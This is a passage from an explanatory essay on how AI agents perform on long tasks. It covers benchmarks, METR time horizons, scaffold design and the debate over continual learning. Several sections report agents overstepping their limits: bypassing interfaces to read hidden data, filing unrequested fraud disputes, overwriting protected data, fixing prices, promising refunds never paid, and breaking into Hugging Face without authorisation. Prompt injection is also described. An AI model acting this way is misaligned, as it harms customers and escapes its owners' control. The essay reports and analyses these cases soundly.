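An automatic diagnosis classed 36.7% of all failures as tool-related and 63.3% as "cognitive", such as misunderstanding the task, stopping too early or combining results wrongly. GPT-5.4 stopped too early in 41% of its failures, but GPT-5.5 did so in under 4%. Bandi and colleagues argue that newer models tend to fail later, when they put the evidence together. Faulty synthesis grew from 11% of GPT-5.4's failures to 20% of GPT-5.5's, but mostly because early stops made up a smaller share of the total.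 With early stops excluded, it rose only from 19% to 21%. For Claude Opus 4.7, the share excluding early stops rose from 14% to 26%, so a drop in early stops doesn't explain the increase.

### Working through the screen

Many programs have no API that the company can use. For these programs, an agent can operate the screen as a person would. The scaffold takes a screenshot, and the model responds with an action, such as a click at certain coordinates or text to type. The scaffold carries out the action and takes another screenshot. This works with almost any program, but a refund that needs three API calls may take dozens of clicks.

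Agents have become good at short jobs of this kind. On the original OSWorld test, where a typical task takes a person about two minutes, the best agent reached 90.2% by August 2026, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). The test's successor, XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), has 108 tasks with a median length of about 1.6 hours. One is an expense claim for which the agent must follow a tutorial, match receipts with bank charges, find an employee's details in an old report and react to an email that arrives halfway through. In some tasks the agent must ask a simulated user for missing information.

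Each task has about 27 checkpoints. Full completion requires passing all of them, while the partial score gives credit for each one passed. For example, an agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints would have an average partial score of 95% but would complete only 25% of the tasks.

| System | Full completion | Partial score | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | The test's makers, at launch in June 2026 |
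| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | The test's makers, at launch |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% | OpenAI, on a subset of the August version |
| Simular Sai | 28.25% | 73.0% | Simular, which helped to create the test |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |

The last three rows come from Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0*, a leaderboard of published results. Astra's 72.6% is a partial score, so it can't be compared with the 20.6% at launch. In principle, an agent with that score could have completed 72.6% of the tasks or none of them. The rate of full completion has probably improved a good deal since June, but we can't tell how much from Anthropic's 41.7%, because the tasks and grading had changed. Speed and cost have improved too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra took about 40 minutes per task in a simulation, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.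 Sai cost $15.70 per task, while Claude Opus 4.8 had cost about $72.

At launch, the agents did worst on long tasks, and the leading models completed none that would take a person more than about 2.7 hours. But the agents could also fail at short tasks, and only 11% of the tasks that a person would finish within half an hour were easy for them. In one of the harder short tasks, the agent has to close a pop-up that moves around the page, and the pop-up has moved by the time the model has decided where to click.

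A more typical failure occurred in a purchase-order task in which colleagues changed the rules by chat message while the agent was working. GPT-5.5, which tends to use code instead of clicking, edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed an approval. The agents spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes.

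### Failures that a better interface can fix

In the refund example, a poor schema could list an "amount" with no unit. If the model sends 54, meaning dollars, to a service that counts in cents, the customer receives 54 cents. Naming the argument "amount in cents" and rejecting refunds that don't match the order would prevent this. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) identifies ambiguous schemas as one reason capable models struggle with unfamiliar servers. It cites a 2025 test in which GPT-5 completed only 44% of tasks.

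A refund also involves two changes, the payment and the entry in the ledger. If the payment succeeds and the ledger entry fails, the books show money that the company no longer has. A database transaction groups changes so that either all of them take effect or none do, but a transaction in the company's database can't include the payment service's records. Developers therefore usually save the refund as pending, make the payment, mark the refund as complete, and check regularly for any that got stuck.

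Retries can duplicate an action. Suppose the refund goes through but the confirmation gets lost. The request times out, so the agent tries again and refunds the customer twice, for a total of $108. The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label for each intended refund. If the payment service receives the same label twice, it returns the first result instead of paying again. The scaffold should generate the label from the order and the item, because the model might create a new one for the second attempt.

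Authentication, the check on who is making a request, can fail to stop an agent from doing more than it should. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) explains that systems behind an MCP server see only the server's identity, not which agent sent the request or why. If the server has permission to refund any order, an agent that should handle only small refunds may be able to refund large ones. Passing on the caller's identity and giving each agent narrow permissions would limit this. Authentication can also lock out legitimate customers. Sierra found that agents on phone calls often misheard a name or email address and then couldn't complete the rest of the task. Letting the caller type the email address would avoid that.

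Programmers used all of these remedies long before language models existed, so applying them is engineering in the sense defined at the start. Their benefit is harder to estimate because the benchmarks mostly use interfaces that work. Bandi and colleagues accepted a task into MCP-Atlas only after an expert had completed it on the real servers. A company that connects an agent to a 20-year-old accounting system will probably see more interface failures than occur in the benchmarks.

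### Failures inside the model

Even the "tool-related" failures in MCP-Atlas are mostly choices by the model. Calling no tool accounted for 10.5% of all failures, choosing the wrong tool for 9.0%, poor recovery from errors for 10.3% and malformed arguments for 6.9%. Clearer schemas and error messages might help with the last three, but eliminating all three would still leave about 74% of the failures.

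Another problem is that agents ignore policies. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy text, GPT-4o's score fell from 61% to 57% on the retail tasks and from 33% to 11% on the airline tasks. The small drop in retail suggests that it relied more on common sense than on the rules there. One rule allows a single exchange per order and requires the agent to collect all the items first, but the agent exchanged one item immediately and then could not exchange the other. Agents also do things nobody asked for. Sierra describes models that correctly order a replacement card and then file a fraud dispute without the customer's permission.

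A developer can turn some of these into interface problems by moving the rule into code. The payment service could refuse any refund after 30 days, and the exchange function could require the customer to confirm the full list of items. This doesn't work for a rule that depends on judgement, such as whether the lamp was already broken when it arrived. It also fails if the agent can find a way around the code. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that in about a third of the task attempts examined, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the interface that a user would see, for example by reading an application's hidden data through the browser.

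The remaining problems depend on the model, and newer models have helped without any change to the tools. GPT-5.5 solved more banking tasks than GPT-5.2 with less than half as many searches per task. This looks like incremental research, since scores keep rising but nobody can yet specify how to build a model that follows every policy.

Misplaced trust in retrieved text may be the most stubborn of these failures. The owner's instructions, the refund policy and the customer's email all reach the model as text in one context window. A search may return an old policy, or a customer may claim that the rules have changed. An attacker can also plant instructions for the agent in an email, web page or tool result, which is known as prompt injection. Narrow permissions and human approval of payments limit the damage, but they don't stop the model from being misled.

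The agent can't ignore every instruction that arrives in a message, either. In the purchase-order task, the chat messages that changed the budget and the approved suppliers were genuine, and agents failed because they didn't act on them. Software can verify who sent a message, but the agent still has to work out whether that person is allowed to change the rule.

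## How much of an agent's autonomy comes from the model and how much from the scaffold?

Closing a company's monthly accounts can take an agent hundreds of tool calls, and a mistake in any one of them can spoil the result. A better model makes fewer mistakes, and a better scaffold can catch some of the rest. To separate the two effects, researchers keep the model fixed and change the scaffold, or the other way round.

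### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent has the same independent chance p of getting each step right, and a single error ruins the job. Then:

chance of finishing n steps = pⁿ

If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it finishes 100 steps 37% of the time, compared with about 90% if it gets each step right 99.9% of the time. It has an even chance of finishing 69 steps at the lower rate and about 690 at the higher one, so a tenth of the error rate allows jobs ten times as long with the same odds of success.

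A human bookkeeper makes mistakes too, but she finds and corrects many of them. If an agent makes errors at a rate e, notices a share c of them and repairs a share r of those it notices, then:

remaining errors per step = e × (1 − c × r)

If the error rate per step, e, is 1% and the agent notices and repairs 90% of its errors, uncorrected errors remain in 0.1% of steps, and it again finishes 100 steps about 90% of the time. A check that good has the same effect as a model that makes a tenth as many errors. If the agent still notices 90% of its errors but repairs only 80% of those, it finishes 76% of the time.

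Checks catch some kinds of error better than others. For example, a ledger won't balance if half of a journal entry is missing, but it will still balance if a van payment is recorded in the wrong account. A model that reviews its own work may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. Some mistakes, such as paying a fraudster, may be impossible to undo.

### How long a task can an agent complete?

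METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures autonomy by the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, at which METR predicts that it will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt them and averages their successful times. The agent then attempts each of more than 100 tasks six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. One can write the curve as:

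success rate = 1 / (1 + (task length / 50% horizon)^b)

A larger b means success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. The horizon does not measure how long the agent runs, since agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person.

METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and in May METR listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks in January 2026 and found that the horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, attributes the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

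The figure for Mythos is a lower bound, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the suite has few very long tasks, and that estimates of how long those tasks take humans are more often guesses. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 already ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Once a model solves nearly everything in the suite, a handful of results determines where the curve crosses 50% success.

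The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and they come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The people timed on them were new to each project, so an employee who knew the project might need much less time. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* adds, citing METR's own list of differences from real work, that the tasks involve no other agents and that mistakes rarely carry a penalty. An agent can therefore do well on these tasks by trial and error and still be unsafe with a company's bank account.

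METR has since extended the test to much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models are weaker at tasks requiring judgement. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

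### Why is the 80% horizon so short?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects to the 50% horizon, the length of task an agent completes half the time, because a company would rarely accept a bookkeeper who fails that often. He points out that the 80% horizon is much shorter. Comparing the two horizons also helps to show how agents fail.

If an agent failed at a constant rate as tasks got longer, as in the 100-step example, its success rate would be:

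success rate = 0.5^(task length / 50% horizon)

The 80% horizon would then be log 0.8 / log 0.5, or 0.32, of the 50% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copies METR's figures, allows a comparison:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant failure rate | Measured 80% horizon | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 49 minutes | 0.17 |
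| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 minutes | 66 minutes | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 232 minutes | 70 minutes | 0.10 |

All three models fall well short of the prediction, probably because tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty for an agent. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 20 hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the other half. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon would be about 3.2 hours and its 80% horizon about 41 minutes, a ratio of 0.21. The ratio is low because failures on the harder tasks pull overall success below 80% early on, but success on the easier tasks then keeps it near 50% for a long time.

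METR's results for GPT-5 fit this explanation. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Similarly, GPT-4o was reliable on some customer-service requests and not on others. A scaffold that lets the agent try again can help with tasks it sometimes fails, but those it always fails require a different approach or a better model.

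The ratios are uncertain. The measured 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 has a 95% interval of 21 to 105 minutes, which includes the predicted 95 minutes, and GPT-5.2's interval also includes its prediction. Errors in the human times would flatten the curve and lower the ratio. The ratio depends on the choice of tasks too. On METR's older suite, Opus 4.5 had almost the same 50% horizon, 4 hours 49 minutes, but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

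The pattern is similar in real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 report on agents inside the company, estimates that agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. If agents failed at a constant rate throughout a task, doubling its length would square the success rate, so 46% would fall to about 21%. The actual rate for the longer tasks was 35%, although the two groups may contain different kinds of work. Success also depended heavily on the job. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

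These rates are far lower than METR's horizons would suggest. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while extrapolations from METR's chart give several hours. Neither side of the comparison is a direct measurement, because his OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools, and the extrapolations estimate horizons from a general capability index. Still, one would expect a gap in this direction when agents move from tidy tasks to ordinary work.

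### One model in two scaffolds

Some critics think METR's chart misses much of the progress because of the scaffolds METR uses. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent improvement in real use came from Claude Code and Codex, not from better models. Marcus similarly credits code interpreters, verification and harnesses.

METR (2026) tested part of this claim in February. It had already measured Opus 4.5 in ReAct, which is little more than the basic agent loop, and GPT-5 in Triframe. In Triframe, one subagent advises on strategy, several propose actions and others rate the proposals, then the scaffold carries out the best one. METR then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex on the same tasks. Both products have much more elaborate prompts, which tell the model to keep to-do lists for long jobs, and each developer has optimised its product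 for its own models.

METR found no significant difference between the scaffolds for either model. It estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from the results and recalculating the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, so the two performed about equally. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it may have been slightly worse.

The products also caused some unusual failures. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering more help to a user who did not exist. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once discovered at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it instead of starting again. METR quadrupled Claude Code's token limit in case it had been running out of tokens, but its time horizon hardly changed.

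METR cautions that its versions of the two products were rough. Claude Code and Codex are also usually used with a person who answers questions and corrects the agent, and the test removed that person. The products may therefore be much better when a programmer works with the agent without being any better when the agent works alone. The result also doesn't refute Marcus on code interpreters, because METR compared sophisticated scaffolds with simple ones, which also provide tools, rather than with no scaffold.

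### Why did GPT-6 Astra score both 62.7% and 99.9%?

In another test, ARC-AGI-3, the scaffold made a large difference. The test consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out by experiment what the controls do and how to win. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs with the number people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another on the same hidden games.

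The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations instead of cutting them off. Neither harness includes an explanation of how the games work.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output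 tokens. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra are consistent with it. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast.

Preserving the reasoning even made up for lower reasoning effort. Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best score in the Standard harness at maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights this result and criticises a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

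But TNW's title overstates the harness's role. With the same two features, Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games, so the harness alone does not explain Astra's near-perfect score. The Standard harness allows a fair comparison, and there the newer model raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%.

The gain can't be split into fixed percentages for model and adapter, because each one's share depends on which is changed first. Switching from Sol to Astra in the Standard harness adds 55 points, and the adapter then adds another 37. If the adapter came first, it would probably add less, since it gave Sol only 25 points on the public games, and the change of model would then account for more. The adapter helps more when the model can make good use of its earlier reasoning.

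This may also explain why METR found so little difference. Its simple scaffolds already let an agent build on earlier results, and the more elaborate products mostly add advice about how to work. The Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, removes part of the model's own work. ARC Prize reports that one prize-winning entry in the same competition scored best with all its additional components switched off, which supports the view that such additions often help little.

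### Letting software design the scaffold

A badly chosen scaffold may make a model look less capable than it is. Developers must decide, for example, when to compact the context, which tools to offer and whether to check an answer before submitting it. Ten options that can each be on or off allow 1,024 combinations, so Sengupta and Wang (2026), in *HARBOR*, argue for searching them automatically. They also observe that the scaffold accounts for most of an agent's code and operational complexity, but the amount of code does not measure how much the scaffold contributes to success.

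In *Meta-Harness* (2026), a coding agent improves the harness while the main model stays fixed. The coding agent reads the code, scores and records of earlier versions, looks for the causes of failures and writes a new version. The researchers think this became practical only with the better coding agents of early 2026. *Self-Harness* (2026) has a model revise the harness it runs in. The software groups the model's failures by type, the model proposes limited changes, and only changes that pass a test go into the next version.

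*HarnessFlow* (2026), a November study, organises such revisions with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. Each point in the tree is a complete harness, and its branches are revised versions. The search picks a promising harness, has a coding agent revise it, tests the new version and uses the score to decide where to look next. The usual rule in this kind of search is to choose the branch with the highest value of:

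average score + k × √(log N / n)

N is the total number of trials, n is the number on this branch, and k controls how much the search explores. Suppose one branch averages 0.60 after 20 trials and another averages 0.55 after four. With k at 0.2, their values are 0.68 and 0.73, so the search tries the less-explored branch next.

Across six benchmarks, *HarnessFlow* improved the average test score by 10.89 percentage points over a plain harness and by 3.95 over *Meta-Harness*. It also cost less to run than any of the hand-built harnesses in the comparison. The model's weights stayed the same, so the improvement must come from the scaffold.

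The best score found in a harness search can easily overstate how good that harness is. If 50 harnesses all had a true success rate of 60%, and a developer tested each on 100 tasks, the luckiest would score about 71%, an apparent gain of 11 points due entirely to chance. *HarnessFlow* reports scores on separate test tasks, which avoids this particular error. *SoL-Pi* (2026), which reviews work on harness search, cites a study that found limited gains on held-out tasks and warned about overlap between the tasks used for searching and testing. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) notes that researchers have used different starting points, budgets and scoring rules, so their results are hard to compare.

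*HarnessFlow* also needs an automatic grader. A company could use old invoices with verified answers to improve how its agent codes transactions. It would have more trouble improving the agent's decisions about when to ask the owner for help, because someone would first have to decide which interruptions were worthwhile.

### How training absorbs the scaffold's tricks

A technique that starts in the scaffold often ends up in the model. Developers once had to prompt models to reason step by step, but later trained reasoning models that do it unprompted. They can do the same for planning, checking and taking notes. To teach planning, for example, they run the model in a scaffold that requires a plan, reward the attempts that succeed and train on them. If planning contributes to success, the model learns to plan without being prompted. OpenAI trains its models with retained reasoning and compaction,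 which helps explain why Astra and Sol did so much better when the harness provided both.

*Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (Anthropic, 2025) describes two common failures in large software projects. An agent would try to build everything at once and run out of context halfway, or a later session would see some finished work and declare the whole project complete. Anthropic changed the scaffold so that the first session wrote a long list of features, all marked as failing. Each later session built one feature, tested it, saved the code and left a progress note.

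*Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) describes a scaffold that divides the work between a planner, a builder and an evaluator. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early when it judged that its context window was filling up, so the scaffold regularly restarted it with a clean context and a handover note. Opus 4.5 largely didn't do this, so Anthropic removed the restarts. With Opus 4.6, it also removed the step that split the work into short stages. It kept the evaluator, which still helped on tasks near the limit of what the model could do alone.

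Models can also build part of the scaffold. In a third ARC-AGI-3 setup, Astra could run code and wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened.

A scaffold component that makes up for a weakness in the model may therefore become unnecessary with the next model release. Other components will remain necessary however good the model becomes. A model cannot learn what is in next month's invoices before they arrive, so the scaffold has to supply them. The payment service must enforce spending limits because even a very reliable model can misread a request.

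### What happens when agents run for days?

One engineer used AI agents to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to the programming language Rust in 11 days. A port suits agents unusually well because the existing program defines what the new one should do, its tests can reveal many errors, and agents can work on different files at the same time. METR would not count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, and the total amount of code likewise overstates how long any one agent had to stay on task. The engineer also remained available to redirect the work.

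*SlopCodeBench* (2026) gives agents no finished program to copy. An agent writes a program and then has to extend its own code repeatedly as the requirements change. Across 20 problems with 93 checkpoints in total, none of the 11 models completed a whole problem, and the best passed 17.2% of the checkpoints. Redundant code increased in about 90% of the runs. In 80%, more of the program's complexity ended up in a few overcomplicated functions. Code in established open-source projects did not deteriorate similarly over time. Instructions to write cleaner code improved the first version but did not stop the decline.

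Newer models may score better, but the pattern conflicts with the simple formula pⁿ, which assumes that step 100 is no harder than step 1. An agent that leaves messy work behind makes each later step harder. A bookkeeping agent that creates a new account for every awkward transaction could balance the books every month and still have an unusable ledger after two years. Checking each month's close would not reveal this, so the scaffold would need a separate check on the ledger's structure.

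Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench* (2025) tests agents over long periods by having a model run a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more money on average than the one human who tried it, but some of its runs broke down. In one, it decided that the business had closed and tried to report the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI. These breakdowns had no clear connection with when the context window filled up, so lack of memory was probably not the main cause.

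Anthropic and Andon Labs then had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real shop in Anthropic's office. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claude into discounts and Claude sold metal cubes below cost. A second trial went considerably better and had few weeks at a loss. It used newer Claude models, better tools for tracking stock and customers, and a rule that the agent must check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Because the model and the scaffold changed together, the trial cannot show which mattered more.

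More time does not necessarily bring proportional progress either. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that human experts cost about $2,500 for each 1%. By that estimate, the agents were cheaper than people only up to a budget of $0 to $3,300, depending on the model.

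### Staying within the job

All of these measures credit an agent for completing a task, even if it uses methods the owner never authorised. In a later version of the vending test, Claude Opus 4.6 earned more than earlier models, partly by agreeing prices with competitors and promising a customer a refund it never paid.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation worked together for days and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without authorisation. In September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a highly capable model, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

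An agent is more likely to overstep its authority on a longer run, because each step is another chance to do so. If the chance were 1 in 10,000 at each step, it would happen in about 1% of jobs with 100 steps and about 63% of jobs with 10,000. Narrow permissions and human approval reduce the risk, but capable agents sometimes find ways around such limits, so the developer also has to train the model to respect them. A higher success rate on long tasks is not evidence that the model respects these limits.

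## Why do researchers disagree about whether engineering will be enough?

Researchers who know all of these results can still disagree about whether today's methods will be enough. Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as how much a model can learn from its context window, and some arises because researchers have different kinds of agents in mind.

### Does an employee have to learn on the job?

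Dwarkesh Patel hosts a podcast of interviews with AI researchers. Patel (2025) describes in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* how he spent over a hundred hours on tools to tidy his transcripts, pick out clips and help him write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these jobs. A new human editor might start at the same level but would improve by noticing what the audience liked, and Patel found no way to make a model do that.

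Patel compares instructing a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of beginners who each get one try. When a student makes her first mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next one. Nobody would learn the saxophone like this, however good the instructions became. Patel admits that models improve within a session. When he rewrites a paragraph of a shared essay, the model's next suggestions are better, but it loses that understanding when the session ends. He estimated that if AI progress stopped, less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away.

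Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that the comparison leaves out most of what a developer can do. The next student can receive hundreds of thousands of tokens of instructions, look up far more and use tools. The teacher can return a student to the same state of mind and try again as often as he likes. For the essays, Mowshowitz suggests filling the context with examples of Patel's earlier edits. Patel had also complained that Claude Code undid an optimisation because its summary had lost the reason for it. Mowshowitz would put the reason in a code comment, where the model would see it before changing anything.

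Later experiments mostly support Mowshowitz on preferences and working habits. For example, the agents that Mirtaheri and colleagues tested did much better when their context included past attempts. Mowshowitz's answer to the saxophone problem is weaker. He is confident that he could write a program that makes a robot play the instrument, but then a programmer has done the learning, and an employer would have to pay a programmer again for every new skill.

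Patel turned this into an argument about cost in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. At a dinner, a biologist told him that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of white blood cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher there said they could easily train a model for that. Patel objects that other laboratories prepare their slides differently, and that a job involves a hundred such judgements a day, which change from one day to the next. At a hypothetical $5,000 per training project, automating a hundred judgements would cost $500,000 for a single job. Automating a whole job could then be too expensive even if known methods can handle each judgement.

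Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the model could run the training itself. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could do much the same. Models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each example, but he considers both differences of degree. Still, poor self-judgement can make a model worse, as it did with Kongsilp's shopping agents, which trained on their own mistaken judgements.

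Greenblatt also thought something other than learning held agents back on most tasks. He said they could not do as well at software engineering as a person given three hours. METR has since measured agents at more than 16 hours, at least on tidy tasks. As that obstacle shrinks, slow learning becomes a more likely reason for an agent to fail at a job.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, rejects the comparison with human learning. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, he argues that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for AI's current path. Transformer quotes his view that scaling will produce "something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". If he is right, better models should gain more from experience without a new learning method. In Epoch AI's board game, newer models began to benefit from practice, which gives his view some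 support, but the benefit soon levelled off.

By December 2025, Patel expected continual learning to arrive gradually, much like in-context learning, which developers are still improving years after GPT-3. He thought a company would probably release an early version in 2026, rivals would copy it, and human-level learning might take another 5 to 10 years. His view is closer to Mowshowitz's than the saxophone comparison suggests, because both expect useful partial versions well before a model learns like a person.

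### Can a long context take the place of learning?

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks AI may transform the economy before anyone solves continual learning. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 interview, he argues that training on a wide range of tasks gives a model many skills that a person would have to learn at work, and that the context window can supply much of the rest. He concedes that learning in context is a little weaker and more short-term than learning on the job, but points out that a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read. He thinks training and in-context learning could bring in trillions of dollars in revenue even if they fall short of human ability.

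Amodei's main example is programming. A new engineer may need six months to understand a company's code, whereas a model reads the code into its context and starts work. Patel objected that programming is unusual because the code already serves as a written memory, and few other jobs have one. Amodei replied that this supports his case, since it shows that the context can hold what a person would have had to learn. Both are right about programming, but it is unclear how much of the knowledge that other jobs require has been written down, or could be.

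A rough calculation suggests that length is not the main obstacle. In a later Dwarkesh Podcast essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over six months of eight-hour working days, that comes to about 2 million words, or 2.7 million tokens, which is only a little more than the largest context windows could hold two years ago. By the earlier formula, the key-value cache would take almost 900 GB, which is expensive but possible. The count leaves out images, the employee's own thinking and everything she learns by practising.

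In a Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Amodei called longer context windows "an engineering and inference problem". Developers have to train models on longer texts and then find enough memory to serve them. He suspects that models lose accuracy on long texts partly because developers trained them on shorter ones. But Patel, who interviewed him, pointed out that windows grew from 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between GPT-3 and GPT-4 Turbo and then stayed in roughly the same range for about two years. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* describes thirtyfold growth per year, which does not match Patel's account. Epoch AI also warns that very long contexts may be too slow or expensive without a lot of progress in hardware and algorithms.

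A model can have the right text in its context window and still use it badly. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay that expects context and notes to be enough for most practical purposes, gives a small example in which an irrelevant note about apples sits at the start of the context. Claude ignores the note, but Kimi K2.5 always brings it up. The essay expects newer models to keep getting better at this. The disease analyst in Continual Learning Bench made the opposite mistake by ignoring relevant earlier studies.

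*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* takes a position between the two camps. It says that models have two superhuman kinds of memory, the knowledge in their weights and hundreds of pages of context, but no way to move information from one to the other. It argues that context is not enough, but that a method for updating the weights may be closer than most people assume.

### Did anyone solve continual learning in 2026?

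Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made the boldest forecast, predicting that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer. A few months earlier, Amodei had said that Anthropic had some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". In the February interview, Amodei was more cautious than Douglas and said there was a good chance of solving it within the next year or two.

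By late November 2026, Douglas's forecast had not come true in any sense that would satisfy Patel. A fair test would be whether a company can hire an agent for ordinary office work and see it keep getting better at unfamiliar tasks for months without losing earlier skills. Nobody has published evidence of such an agent. The best systems in Continual Learning Bench achieved about a quarter of the available improvement. Asawa, who led that work, told Snorkel AI that a person stops re-exploring a codebase after a task or two, while a coding agent does it again every session. He said of the human ability, "That capability just doesn't exist in coding agents today." The gains in the Illinois weight-editing experiment, which The Rio Times reported on 26 November, did not accumulate.

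There has been some progress of the kind Douglas forecast, though. Cursor updates a model from real use several times a day, OpenAI sells agents that it says keep learning from feedback, and several laboratories have trained models on a few skills in sequence with little forgetting. Douglas did not define "satisfying", so a lenient judge could count some of this as satisfying. Patel's forecast for 2026 came closer to what happened. It predicted an early version of continual learning that would count as progress but fall well short of a person.

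### Why do models need so much more practice?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the underlying problem is generalisation. In November 2025, he told Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, but developers train models like the first. By this reasoning, a bookkeeping agent trained on thousands of practice invoices would be excellent at invoices but poor at the first unusual lease.

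Patel's essay in Dwarkesh Podcast quantifies the gap between how much data people and AI systems learn from. By adulthood, a person has encountered about 200 million tokens of language, while developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions. At 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens, that is 50,000 to 500,000 times as many. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Self-driving systems have needed at least a thousand times more data, even if the teenager's 16 years of physical experience count as practice.

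Larger models learn more from each token, so perhaps size will close the gap. Patel tests this with a formula from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022, which predicts a model's error from its number of weights N and training tokens D:

error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

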